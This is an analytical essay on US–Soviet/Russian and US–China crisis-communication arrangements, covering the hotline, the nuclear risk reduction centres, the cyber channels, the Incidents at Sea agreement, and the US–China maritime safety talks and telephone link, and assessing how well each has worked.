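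A hotline cannot make leaders use it, tell the truth or want a way out of a crisis. Miller notes that Henry Kissinger recalled sending a hotline message during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure", and that Jimmy Carter claimed to have sent his toughest message as president over it after the invasion of Afghanistan. Because the link is fast, leaders may also answer before their diplomats and intelligence services have reported. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that the link, which is supposed to help stop a war, might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange". The two governments later added fax and, from 2008, email to the satellite circuits in use since 1978, but Miller finds similar doubts in more recent studies of nuclear communications.

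### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In the early 1980s a group led by two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, proposed centres in Washington and Moscow that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock, manage crises such as nuclear terrorism, and hold discussions on doctrine and forces. Several alarms in the autumn of 1983 strengthened their case, including one in which a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five American missiles.

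The centres that the Reagan administration and the Soviets agreed on in September 1987 do much less, passing on the notifications that other agreements require. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) point out in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that declassified CIA reports indicate the American delegation suggested wider roles and the Soviets insisted on a narrow nuclear one. This counts against the suspicion, held by some American commentators, that Reagan shrank the proposal to keep Congress out of the negotiations.

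The American centre opened on 1 April 1988 in the U.S. State Department, and its counterpart is in the Russian defence ministry. Watch officers work in three eight-hour shifts. According to the NRRC's description of its watch centre, a Russian speaker must always be on duty, and written procedures cover each kind of message. After a visit, Hammer (2023) reported in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* that the office has two backup sites and that its links to Russia run over satellites and undersea cables.

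The messages follow fixed formats. Under a 1988 agreement, for instance, each country gives at least 24 hours' notice before testing a long-range ballistic missile and states the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warhead should land. A watch officer can send such a notice without asking a minister, because the governments agreed on its contents in advance.

In its first year the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union under two agreements. It has since taken on agreements with many other countries. The following totals come from figures that the centre's director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov. They include notifications both sent and received, and cover all the centre's partners, not only Russia.

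| Subject | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strategic nuclear weapons (New START) | 2,368 | 2,073 |
| Armies and exercises in Europe (Vienna Document) | 1,918 | 1,597 |
| Conventional weapons in Europe (CFE Treaty) | 1,024 | 899 |
| Observation flights (Open Skies Treaty, which the US left in 2020) | 1,004 | none |
| Chemical weapons | 171 | 199 |
| Missile and space launches (Hague Code of Conduct) | 44 | 180 |

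Few of the centre's notifications concern cyber incidents. It handled 26 cyber notifications from 2017 to 2022, counting exchanges with European countries as well as Russia.

### Why routine traffic matters

On 11 September 2001 the United States went to DEFCON 3, as it had in 1973 to get Moscow's attention, but this time it wanted to keep Moscow from misreading the alert. The attack on the Pentagon had cut the normal military link, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a message through the risk reduction centre announcing the alert and adding, "This is not directed at Russia". No treaty required the message, and no set form existed for it. It could go out at once because staff at both ends were already on duty and had been exchanging messages all day.

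Gottemoeller and Zhukov compare this with a 1995 incident in which Russian radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway and President Yeltsin's aides brought him the case used to authorize a nuclear strike. Norwegian scientists had notified the Russian foreign ministry in advance, but for reasons still unknown the notice never reached the officers watching the radar. They think it would have arrived if Norway had sent it through the Russian centre. That seems likely because the centre is part of the defence ministry, but it cannot be tested. Historians disagree about how close Yeltsin came to a decision.

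A warning works only if someone promptly receives it and passes it to the right agency. American calls on military lines to Beijing have gone unanswered. The American and Russian centres test their link every two hours, with a person at each end. Daily traffic also makes an unusual message less alarming. Someone who receives a president's message on the hotline will assume that something is very wrong before reading it, but may not assume this about a watch officer's notice. But a watch officer can't bargain or make promises, and the effect of any notice depends on who reads it and what they do next.

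Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, has reason to think well of the centres, but she and Zhukov concede that the number of messages exchanged does not prove that the risk of war fell. Little public evidence links the centres to the absence of an accidental war.

The traffic continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 but collapsed when Russia suspended New START the following year. Until then the American centre had received more than a thousand Russian messages a year. Hammer reported that officials expected the new total to be less than a tenth of the 2019 figure. Apart from occasional notices of missile launches, only the tests remained, which keep the operators in practice but give analysts no useful information.

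### The cyber measures of 2013

In June 2011 American and Russian officials met in Washington to discuss how to keep a computer intrusion from escalating into a larger conflict. They planned to have three new mechanisms working by the end of that year, FedScoop reported. It took until 17 June 2013 for Presidents Obama and Putin to announce them, along with a working group. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, a fact sheet, describes all four measures:

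- The two countries' computer emergency response teams, the offices that help defend national networks, would exchange technical details of malicious software that appeared to come from the other's territory.
- Either government could use the risk reduction centres to make a formal inquiry about a serious cyber incident.
- A secure voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.
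- A working group would assess new threats and propose joint responses.

The voice line reversed the choice of 1963, but for officials a step below the leaders, who could talk through technical details without committing their presidents. The centres had a harder task with cyber incidents than with missiles. A missile test has a time and a place, and the country conducting it knows both. An inquiry about an intrusion comes from the victim, who may not know who is responsible and may have to reveal how it detected the attack in order to be believed. (The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing are planning could run into the same problem.)

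The working group first met in Washington on 21 and 22 November 2013 and discussed the new measures, crime and rules for state behaviour. The two sides agreed to meet "on a regular and scheduled basis", according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*. After Russia annexed Crimea a few months later, the United States suspended the presidential commission to which the working group belonged, and the group's work stopped. The link between the risk reduction centres stayed open because it rested on the 1987 agreement and served many other purposes.

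### The warning of October 2016

On 7 October 2016, American intelligence and homeland security officials said publicly that they were confident the Russian government had directed the theft of emails from American political organizations. They also said that most of the scanning and probing of state election systems came from servers operated by a Russian company, but that they could not yet attribute this activity to the Russian government.

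On 31 October, eight days before the presidential election, the United States raised its concerns about election systems through the risk reduction centres. Officials later told reporters that the United States had said it had detected malicious activity from servers in Russia, and had warned that interference in the election would be unacceptable. Moscow confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election, when it denied the accusation.

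The channel delivered the message promptly, but it is much less clear whether the message changed Russian conduct. Obama said that December that he had told Putin in September to "cut it out" and that the United States had then seen no further tampering with the election process. But a US indictment of July 2018 charges that in November 2016, before the vote, Russian military intelligence officers sent more than a hundred emails designed to trick election officials in Florida into opening malicious software. No court has tried those officers, but if the charge is right, the warning did not stop all the activity it covered. The publication of stolen emails also continued until the eve of the election.

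There is no evidence that anyone changed votes. The Russians may have held back because of American warnings, or they may never have planned to go that far. Even if a warning restrained them, the October message was only one of several. The director of the CIA had complained to the head of Russia's security service in August, and Obama had spoken to Putin in person. The message put a specific complaint on record in a form that Moscow could not claim to have missed, but it is doubtful that it achieved anything more. The complaint was also easy to deny, because the American attribution was still tentative when the message arrived.

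### The ransomware talks and the REvil arrests

The next attempt concerned criminal hackers. In May 2021 hackers believed to be in Russia locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast, and demanded a ransom. Another group, REvil, attacked the meat company JBS soon afterwards. At a summit in Geneva on 16 June, President Biden gave President Putin a list of sixteen kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits, and the two agreed that experts would discuss ransomware. The White House and the Kremlin ran these talks directly, and the Americans used them to pass on information about particular suspects in Russia.

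For months it produced few visible results. REvil struck again in early July through the software company Kaseya, affecting hundreds of businesses. On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service announced that, at the request of the United States, it had searched 25 addresses linked to 14 alleged members of REvil. An American official said that one of those arrested was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack.

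The arrests were the most concrete result of any US–Russian cyber channel, and they were public. But they demanded little of Moscow, because REvil had already gone offline under pressure from foreign law enforcement and the suspects were criminals whom the Russian government could disown. As with the air defence radar tests of the 1970s, Russia could change its conduct without admitting anything. The timing also raised suspicion, because Russian troops were massing near Ukraine and hackers defaced Ukrainian government websites that same day. Some observers took the arrests as a reminder of what Washington would lose if it punished Russia over Ukraine. The timing is consistent with that reading, but also with a slow investigation that happened to finish in January.

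Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In April a Russian Security Council official said Washington had withdrawn from the talks and closed the channel. The prosecutions continued without American help and narrowed to charges involving stolen payment data and malicious software. In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years in prison.

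### The links in 2026

In June 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the nuclear hotlines were working and that Moscow would keep its arrangements with Washington on missile launches and large strategic exercises (Life.ru's *Горячие линии работают* (2026)). A bill before the US House of Representatives would write the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center into law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

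Attempts to extend these practices have made little progress. The United States has proposed launch notices and crisis communications among the five nuclear powers recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but as of May the five had not agreed. In August Russia's foreign ministry rejected an appeal by the United States and forty other countries for at least a day's notice of long-range missile tests and space launches, RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) reports. Russia already gives the United States such notice of its missile tests under the 1988 agreement.

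Working communication lines have not led the United States and Russia back to wider talks. The United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Russia still saw no basis for resuming it in October 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). A month later, Putin joined the pledge in Shenzhen to discuss nuclear risks.

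Much less of the 2013 cyber arrangement is publicly visible. Neither government has announced a revival of the working group or the ransomware talks. The named American user of the voice line was the White House cybersecurity coordinator, a post the White House abolished in 2018, and it is not publicly known whether anyone now answers the line. The most likely surviving route for an urgent inquiry is through the risk reduction centres, which still covered cyber incidents when Gamberini visited the American one in late 2024.

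## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

Hotlines and risk reduction centres connect capitals, but the Incidents at Sea Agreement was written for ship captains and pilots, who might have only minutes to avoid a collision and no time to consult Washington or Moscow.

### Collisions and mock attacks

In the 1950s the worst violence was in the air. American aircraft flew near and sometimes inside Soviet territory to locate radars, and Soviet forces shot down some of the aircraft. In July 1953 American fighters shot down a Soviet passenger plane. More than a hundred airmen died in this period, according to *Incidents at Sea*, McKinney's (2019) review of David Winkler's book of the same name. Satellites later took over much of this reconnaissance, but by then the Soviets were expanding their navy in response to American missile submarines. They first sent unarmed spy ships that resembled trawlers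 and cut in close to American aircraft carriers. By the late 1960s Soviet warships were confronting American ones.

American and Soviet crews played chicken, pushed ships aside with their hulls, flew low over decks, aimed guns and missile launchers at each other, and shone searchlights onto bridges at night. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes two of the worst cases. In the Sea of Japan, the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships while trying to stop them from disrupting flights from the carrier *Hornet*. In the Norwegian Sea on 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber that had made several close passes of the USS *Essex* crashed on its next pass, killing its whole crew. Mock attacks carried a further risk because the targeted crew could not be sure an attack was fake until it ended without a shot.

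The United States proposed talks in April 1968, and the Soviets accepted in November 1970. McKinney's review suggests that the Soviets feared one of their own young, inexperienced officers might rashly start a confrontation between the superpowers. The Americans rejected a Soviet proposal for a fixed minimum distance between ships and aircraft, as Pedrozo recounts. They also insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The rules therefore cover submarines only on the surface. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet Navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

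### Rules, signals and complaints

Captains must follow the international rules for preventing collisions and stay well clear of the other side's ships. A ship watching another must keep far enough away to avoid any risk of collision and must not hinder or endanger it. Ships and aircraft must not get in the way of a vessel that is launching aircraft or refuelling at sea. Nobody may simulate an attack, light up a ship's bridge, launch objects towards a passing ship or perform aerobatics over one. The 1973 protocol, which extended the agreement to civilian ships, requires both governments to tell merchant crews about the agreement but places no obligations on the crews.

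Captains who shared no language also needed a way to tell each other what they were about to do. In 1974 the navies adopted a table of coded signals, which ships can send by flag, flashing light or radio. For example, RT9 followed by a 6 means "I shall cross astern at a distance of 600 meters". UY3 warns of gunnery practice and gives the direction of the danger. The reply ZL1 means that the other crew has understood.

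When an encounter goes wrong, one navy complains to the other. In April 1980, American naval officials complained to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, Rear Admiral Sakulkin, about the treatment of the USS *Harlan County*. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), which American captains used as their instructions until 2021, explains that such exchanges "are not diplomatic protests and should not be characterized as such". The government makes diplomatic protests through diplomats, so an attaché can complain about a reckless pilot without turning the matter into a dispute between governments.

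### The annual review

Preparation for each review started at sea. Under the 2008 instructions, an American ship had to report a possible violation by either side promptly by message and send a detailed written report within 15 working days. The report included a chronology with positions, courses and speeds, a reconstruction on charts, and photographs or film. The U.S. Navy considered narrated video "by far the most convincing evidence of a violation" and preferred it to show part of the American ship in the foreground to indicate the distance. Close-ups taken for intelligence purposes were of little use. Fleet commanders kept the material until they had the results of the review.

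The navies take turns hosting the reviews, and senior officers lead the delegations. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American side at the first review in May 1973, told his team not to posture, to take no interest in Soviet secrets, and to "admit to yourselves that the Russians could be right". *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that when the meeting opened, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev angrily asked where his delegation's luggage was. An airline had lost it, but Weinel replied that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev ordered breakfast and spent the rest of his visit telling people how honest Weinel was.

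The delegations then go through the year's encounters. They keep the details to themselves to encourage frank discussion, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Yet the 2008 instructions state that the details of an incident do not normally merit classification. The navies could often have published their film of a near-collision, so privacy mainly protected what officers said to each other about it. Either government could still describe the results, and John Lehman, the Navy Secretary, gave his favourable news conference three weeks after the 1983 review.

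The agenda was also narrow. Officers came to discuss ships and aircraft. When Washington wanted to protest about other matters, it usually cut the entertainment, as it did in 1980. Winkler notes that in 1982 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger forbade the American delegation to travel overnight outside Moscow.

### How far did incidents fall?

Incidents are usually said to have fallen from one hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo takes these figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and does not explain who counted the incidents or how they defined one. The count probably came from the US Navy, which was a party to the incidents and often the side complaining about them.

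The starting figure of a hundred incidents a year is hard to reconcile with Winkler's own research. Another review of his book, Bogart's *Incidents at Sea*, says it lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972, an average of about nine a year. Even if most of them came in the late 1960s, the higher figure must include many lesser encounters that Winkler left out or could not trace.

Later American practice shows that such counts can change with reporting instructions. In a March 2022 message, *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information*, the U.S. Navy's headquarters complained that its ships were reporting too few incidents with Russia and that this weakened the American position at the annual talks. It told commanders to report an encounter as a violation when in doubt, and added that an encounter could be "safe and professional" by one set of navy criteria and still break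 the agreement. Such an order would raise the number of reported violations even if Russian pilots flew exactly as before.

Still, incidents probably did decline. Winkler, who has interviewed many of the American participants, concludes that the number and severity of incidents dropped substantially in the first decade. It is harder to say how much the agreement contributed, because Nixon's visit to Moscow in 1972 began a period of better relations in which both governments had reason to restrain their captains anyway. The best evidence for the agreement therefore comes from after that period ended. In 1985, when relations had been poor for years, Lehman still described the frequency of incidents as "way down", according to FAS. He gave no numbers, but his remark suggests that better relations were not the only cause of the decline.

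### Four hard cases

In October 1973, less than eighteen months after the signing, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Arab–Israeli war. No serious incident occurred between them, and Pedrozo gives the agreement part of the credit. That is plausible, since captains on both sides now had common rules for crowded waters. But they also had strong reason to be cautious, because American forces were on heightened alert and Brezhnev was threatening to act alone, and either the rules or this caution could explain the lack of serious incidents.

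The evidence from 1983 is better because the United States complained under the agreement and, by American accounts, the Soviets changed their behaviour during the crisis. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, flight KAL 007, west of Sakhalin Island. When American and Japanese ships searched for the wreckage, Soviet ships tried to interfere. The Americans protested as the agreement prescribed. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets, "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said that they did. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, whom Winkler also quotes, said the Soviets discussed their conduct openly at the next review and worked hard to restore confidence.

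In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead Major Arthur Nicholson, an American liaison officer. The killing delayed that year's naval review, although the invasion of Afghanistan had not delayed the review in 1980. The review's narrow agenda gave it some protection from unrelated disputes, but the two governments could still delay it when they were angry enough.

The fourth case, in the Black Sea, arose from a legal disagreement. Ships have a right of "innocent passage" through another country's territorial sea, so they may cross it if they do nothing threatening. The Soviets held that foreign warships needed permission. The Americans disagreed, and in 1979 President Carter began a programme of sending ships through disputed waters to assert the American position. The cruiser *Yorktown* and the destroyer *Caron* had sailed close to the Soviet coast in 1986 and drawn a diplomatic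 protest, according to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018). When they returned on 12 February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately rammed them off Crimea.

IncSea covers only waters outside the territorial sea, so its rules did not settle who was at fault, but the admirals still discussed the ramming at their review that summer. A Soviet admiral called the American operations "unnecessarily provocative". According to McKinney, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American delegation, agreed and afterwards recommended that the United States "back off". Mustin would have found it very hard to say this in public, because it would have sounded like an admission that the Soviets had been right to ram two American ships.

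The admirals could not change either country's legal position. After several rounds of talks, the two governments issued a joint statement at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on 23 September 1989, accepting that all ships, including warships, have the right of innocent passage without notice or permission. The Soviets had given way on the law, and on McKinney's reading the Americans tacitly accepted in return that they no longer needed to demonstrate the right so provocatively.

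In June 1989 the two militaries reached an agreement on dangerous military activities, which officers had drafted using IncSea as their template. It covered, among other things, accidental entry into the other side's territory and the hazardous use of lasers.

### Why it lasted

Sean Lynn-Jones, an American scholar of international security, titled his 1985 study of the agreement *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*. The agreement may have survived because the navies ran it themselves and kept it quiet. Winkler particularly credits the attaché channel, which bypassed the foreign ministries, and the annual reviews. Officers who had handled ships could judge from a chart whether a manoeuvre was reckless, and they lost little by admitting a mistake in private. The private exchange with Mustin supports this explanation, as do the changes Lehman said both sides made after complaints.

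A simpler explanation is that both navies had ships all over the world and wanted them to move freely. The two governments often worked together on this in negotiations on the law of the sea, and Pedrozo thinks this shared interest is why the agreement worked. Zhang, in *Beyond Competition*, is more sceptical about how much they shared. He argues from American records that each government cared most about reducing incidents in ways that suited its own strategy, and that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation". The lack of rules on submarines and fixed distances supports his first point. The second understates the agreement's value, because fewer collisions make a rivalry safer.

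The two explanations overlap. Captain Edward Melanson, a member of the American delegation, thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with its American counterpart set it apart from the rest of the Soviet military. If he was right, navy control was both a good way to run the arrangement and part of what the Soviets wanted from it. This too is an American's view of Soviet motives, and McKinney's main criticism of Winkler's book is that it uses almost no Russian sources.

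On balance, the shared interest probably made the agreement possible, and the private, professional format helped it through years such as 1980 and 1983, when a more public dialogue would have been an obvious thing to cancel. Format alone could not have done it. In the Black Sea the same officers met in the same way, but they could not resolve a dispute in which their governments wanted different things. (The later US–China maritime agreement borrowed the private annual meeting without a shared view of the law, which makes it a useful comparison.)

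### The agreement with Russia today

After the Cold War, Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations and the reviews became almost a formality. They mattered more after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The navies did not meet again until 2015, according to *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Talks on Avoiding Accidental Clashes* in The Moscow Times. Copp (2016) reported in *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* that the 2016 review went ahead even though the US Navy had otherwise stopped regular contact with Russia. The head of the US Navy, Admiral John Richardson, said he wished he could have more such dialogues with his Russian counterpart.

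In 2016, when close passes were in the news again, Winkler called them "rare hiccups" in a 44-year record. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea*, written after the cruiser *Chancellorsville* and a Russian warship nearly collided in 2019, instead lists a series of unsafe Russian manoeuvres and argues that the US Navy was losing a game of chicken under the agreement.

The last publicly known review took place in May 2021. The US Navy was still preparing for another when it sent its message about underreporting on 8 March 2022, twelve days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Neither government has announced that it is leaving the agreement, so the rules still apply, but it is not publicly known whether the two navies have discussed incidents face to face since 2021. In February 2026 the two countries agreed in Abu Dhabi to restore high-level military communication,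 suspended since autumn 2021, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). That could help in an emergency, but it does not replace an annual review with charts and film.

Russia has similar agreements with many other NATO members, and their standing is mixed too. Vedomosti reported in September 2026 that Norway planned to hold consultations with Russia on incidents at sea by the end of the year. A few days later the Russian embassy in Oslo said it had received no such proposal, according to RT. Denmark has no such agreement. The Russian embassy in Copenhagen said in October that Denmark had refused to discuss one, the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. The embassy said that a Danish military helicopter had come within ten metres of a Russian warship in June, and that a Russian corvette in the Baltic had fired two red flares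 towards another Danish military helicopter in September.

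## US–China military safety talks and crisis lines

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for their naval captains, and then met every year to discuss how well the two navies had followed them. The United States and China set up a similar channel in 1998, with meetings but no rules. They have since added rules and a telephone line, but either government can still decline to meet or to take a call.

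### The 1998 agreement and the EP-3 collision

American ships and aircraft regularly gather intelligence off the Chinese coast, much of it inside China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore where a coastal state controls fishing and minerals. The United States holds that foreign militaries may operate there as freely as on the high seas, while China claims a right to object to surveillance that threatens its security. The United States responded with diplomatic protests and with naval operations meant to assert its view. It also tried talks with China, as UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences* recounts.

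The US and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in Beijing on 19 January 1998. The *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1998) provides for annual meetings of two or three days, with an admiral or general leading each delegation. Working groups of experts report to the annual meeting, and the two sides can hold special meetings on particular problems if both agree. They set each agenda by consensus, so either side can keep a subject off it. The suggested subjects include search and rescue and avoiding accidents, but no article sets rules for how captains should act near the other side's ships.

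The details of the talks "shall remain between the Parties" "to foster a free exchange of views". However, the heads of delegation must sign a summary of each annual meeting, and either government may release it. On paper, this is more open than the old US–Soviet arms control commission, which could publish nothing unless both commissioners consented.

The first serious test came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft about 70 miles from Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. Each government blamed the other's pilot.

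The collision followed a series of close intercepts. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that Chinese fighters had intercepted 44 American reconnaissance flights in recent months, coming within 30 feet six times, and that the United States had protested in December. The MMCA provided a forum for complaints but, unlike IncSea, no agreed rules for judging the pilots' conduct.

It also did not help in the first hours, since it created meetings but no means of urgent contact. Even the American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific, spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. The crew went home after diplomats negotiated a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without clearance, but did not apologize for the flight.

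The two militaries did use the MMCA afterwards, holding a special meeting on Guam in September 2001 and an annual meeting in Shanghai the following April. The American press release on the Shanghai meeting, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002), called the atmosphere "professional and cooperative". The release is only about 260 words long, although the meeting was the first annual one after a fatal collision.

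Washington restricted other contacts with the Chinese military after the collision. The Pentagon reviewed its exchanges sceptically and resumed them cautiously, and Rumsfeld restarted the higher-level defence talks in 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). The United States had also suspended military contacts after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, according to a later edition of the report, *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2015). The United States therefore had military channels with China before it began to argue that they should stay open through any dispute.

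### The Defense Telephone Link

In February 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up the Defense Telephone Link, a secure line between them, and the ministers first spoke on it that April. It later gained video. The procedure for using it in a crisis appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015).

The side that wants to talk sends a written proposal with the names of the caller and the person it wants to reach, the reason for the call, and a date and time, with an alternative. The caller's side should normally give 48 hours' notice, and the other side should accept or decline in writing within 24 hours. In a crisis, a government may request a call without advance notice, and if the person it asks for is unavailable, the two sides may agree on someone else. The other side may still decline, because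 the entire procedure is voluntary.

Part of the reason is technical. A text message on the Washington–Moscow hotline can arrive without anyone agreeing to receive it, but a phone conversation requires a Chinese minister to agree to come to the phone.

The other reason is probably the way the Chinese armed forces make decisions. They are commanded by the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and not by the defence minister, who is the American secretary's usual counterpart. A minister who took a call about a collision without notice might have no authority to say anything useful and would be wary of saying something unapproved. Written notice gives Beijing time to settle its position and decide who should state it, but it removes most of the speed that a crisis line is meant to provide.

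The telephone and video links have sometimes worked. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, told the Senate in 2021 that he had called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 because intelligence suggested that the Chinese feared an American attack. He assured Li that none was coming. The two spoke again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. Milley was defending his own conduct against critics, and Beijing has not published its version, but the episode is the clearest known case of the two militaries talking directly to correct a dangerous misreading. Their top officers had already signed an agreement in Beijing in August 2017 to increase communication between their joint staffs (Garamone 2017, *U.S., Chinese Military Leaders Sign Agreement to Increase Communication*).

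### The rules of 2014 and 2015

For sixteen years the annual maritime talks produced no rules of conduct. That changed after 19 August 2014, when a Chinese fighter flew within about 30 feet of an American P-8 patrol aircraft east of Hainan and, by the Pentagon's account, rolled over it. The Americans pressed for assurances, and two working groups of officers and officials then held five week-long meetings in eight weeks, according to *When Eagle Meets Dragon*. The two governments announced two memoranda when Presidents Obama and Xi met in November. Ben Rhodes, an Obama adviser, said the aim was to "avoid inadvertent escalation", as the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command reported at the time.

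One memorandum, *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2014), covers conduct. Its preamble refers to the international collision regulations, which bind both countries, and to the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary code that both navies helped write and that repeats several of IncSea's prohibitions. The first rules dealt only with ships. In September 2015 the two sides added an annex on aircraft, under which pilots should keep a secure distance, communicate clearly and refrain from "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", as quoted in The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents*.

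The other memorandum, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014), covers less than its title suggests. It has two annexes. One covers briefings about published documents such as defence white papers, and the other covers invitations to observe exercises, which the host should send at least eight weeks ahead. Neither provides for advance notice of a missile test. The Americans had wanted to include missile launches, and some Chinese officers said privately that they wanted notice of American arms sales to Taiwan. Neither government accepted the other's proposal.

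These last details come from *In confidence will we know if US China CBMs are working*, an assessment of the memoranda by Mira Rapp-Hooper and Bonnie Glaser for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Rapp-Hooper and Glaser note that outsiders cannot assume that either side is complying, because participation is voluntary, and cannot check, because each side needs the other's written consent to disclose the notifications it receives. They suggest that the best available test is whether either government publicizes a dangerous encounter, which would mean the agreements are failing. If the agreements are working, they write, "we may expect to hear relatively little of them".

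But silence is poor evidence, since a government that wants good relations before a summit may not disclose a near-collision. Rapp-Hooper and Glaser also overstate the contrast with IncSea, which they think has no such confidentiality. The American and Soviet navies kept the details of their reviews private too, and the larger difference is that they had binding rules to discuss.

Encounters can be hard to judge even without secrecy. In September 2015, as the two governments were completing the air annex, a Chinese jet passed in front of an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft. The crew called the intercept "unsafe", but a Pentagon spokesman said there was no indication of a near-collision, according to The Diplomat's *No More Dangerous Intercepts for US, China Miltary Aircraft?* (2015). Since an aircrew and its own headquarters can describe the same pass so differently, two rival air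 forces will often disagree too.

Chinese and American commentators both considered the memoranda incomplete. In *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* (2015), Zhou Bo, an honorary fellow of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, called them the first confidence-building measures the two militaries had managed to conclude. The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) also welcomed the rules but warned that they did not address the "fundamental differences" between the two countries and so would not prevent some future incidents. The rules covered how pilots should fly near each other but did not settle whether the American aircraft should be there at all.

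### The breakdown of 2022 and 2023

On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China. Three days later China cancelled a planned call between senior commanders, the annual Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) meetings.

By cancelling both the policy talks and the maritime meetings, Beijing also stopped the review of every safety arrangement the two militaries had. Under the 2014 and 2015 texts, officials review the notifications and the use of the telephone link at a meeting held alongside the policy talks, and they review the rules of behaviour at the maritime meetings. The arrangements remained in force, the telephone link stayed in place, and the two defence ministers still met in Cambodia that November.

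The link was tested on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was collecting intelligence, and Beijing said it was a weather airship that had blown off course. Immediately afterwards, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry later said that by using force the United States had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation.

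The Chinese turned down a request, as the procedure allowed, although press accounts often describe this as an unanswered call. The refusal therefore reflects the design of the link more than a breach of it. It had limited consequences because the balloon was already in the sea and the two foreign ministries were still in contact. If the fighter had instead collided with a Chinese aircraft, leaving survivors in the water, a day's wait for a written reply could have been much more dangerous.

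Meanwhile, the United States was reporting more frequent encounters in the air and at sea. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of US aircraft by Chinese aircraft over the previous two years, more than in the decade before that. Including intercepts of allied aircraft, the total was nearly 300. The Pentagon released photographs and video of some of them. Later that month the Chinese defence ministry published its own video, which it said showed an American destroyer cutting across the bow of a Chinese warship.

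The American figure has the same weaknesses as the incident counts under IncSea. But a jump of that size is hard to explain by changes in reporting alone, and the published footage shows some very close passes. The rise began before August 2022, so the cancelled meetings cannot have caused all of it.

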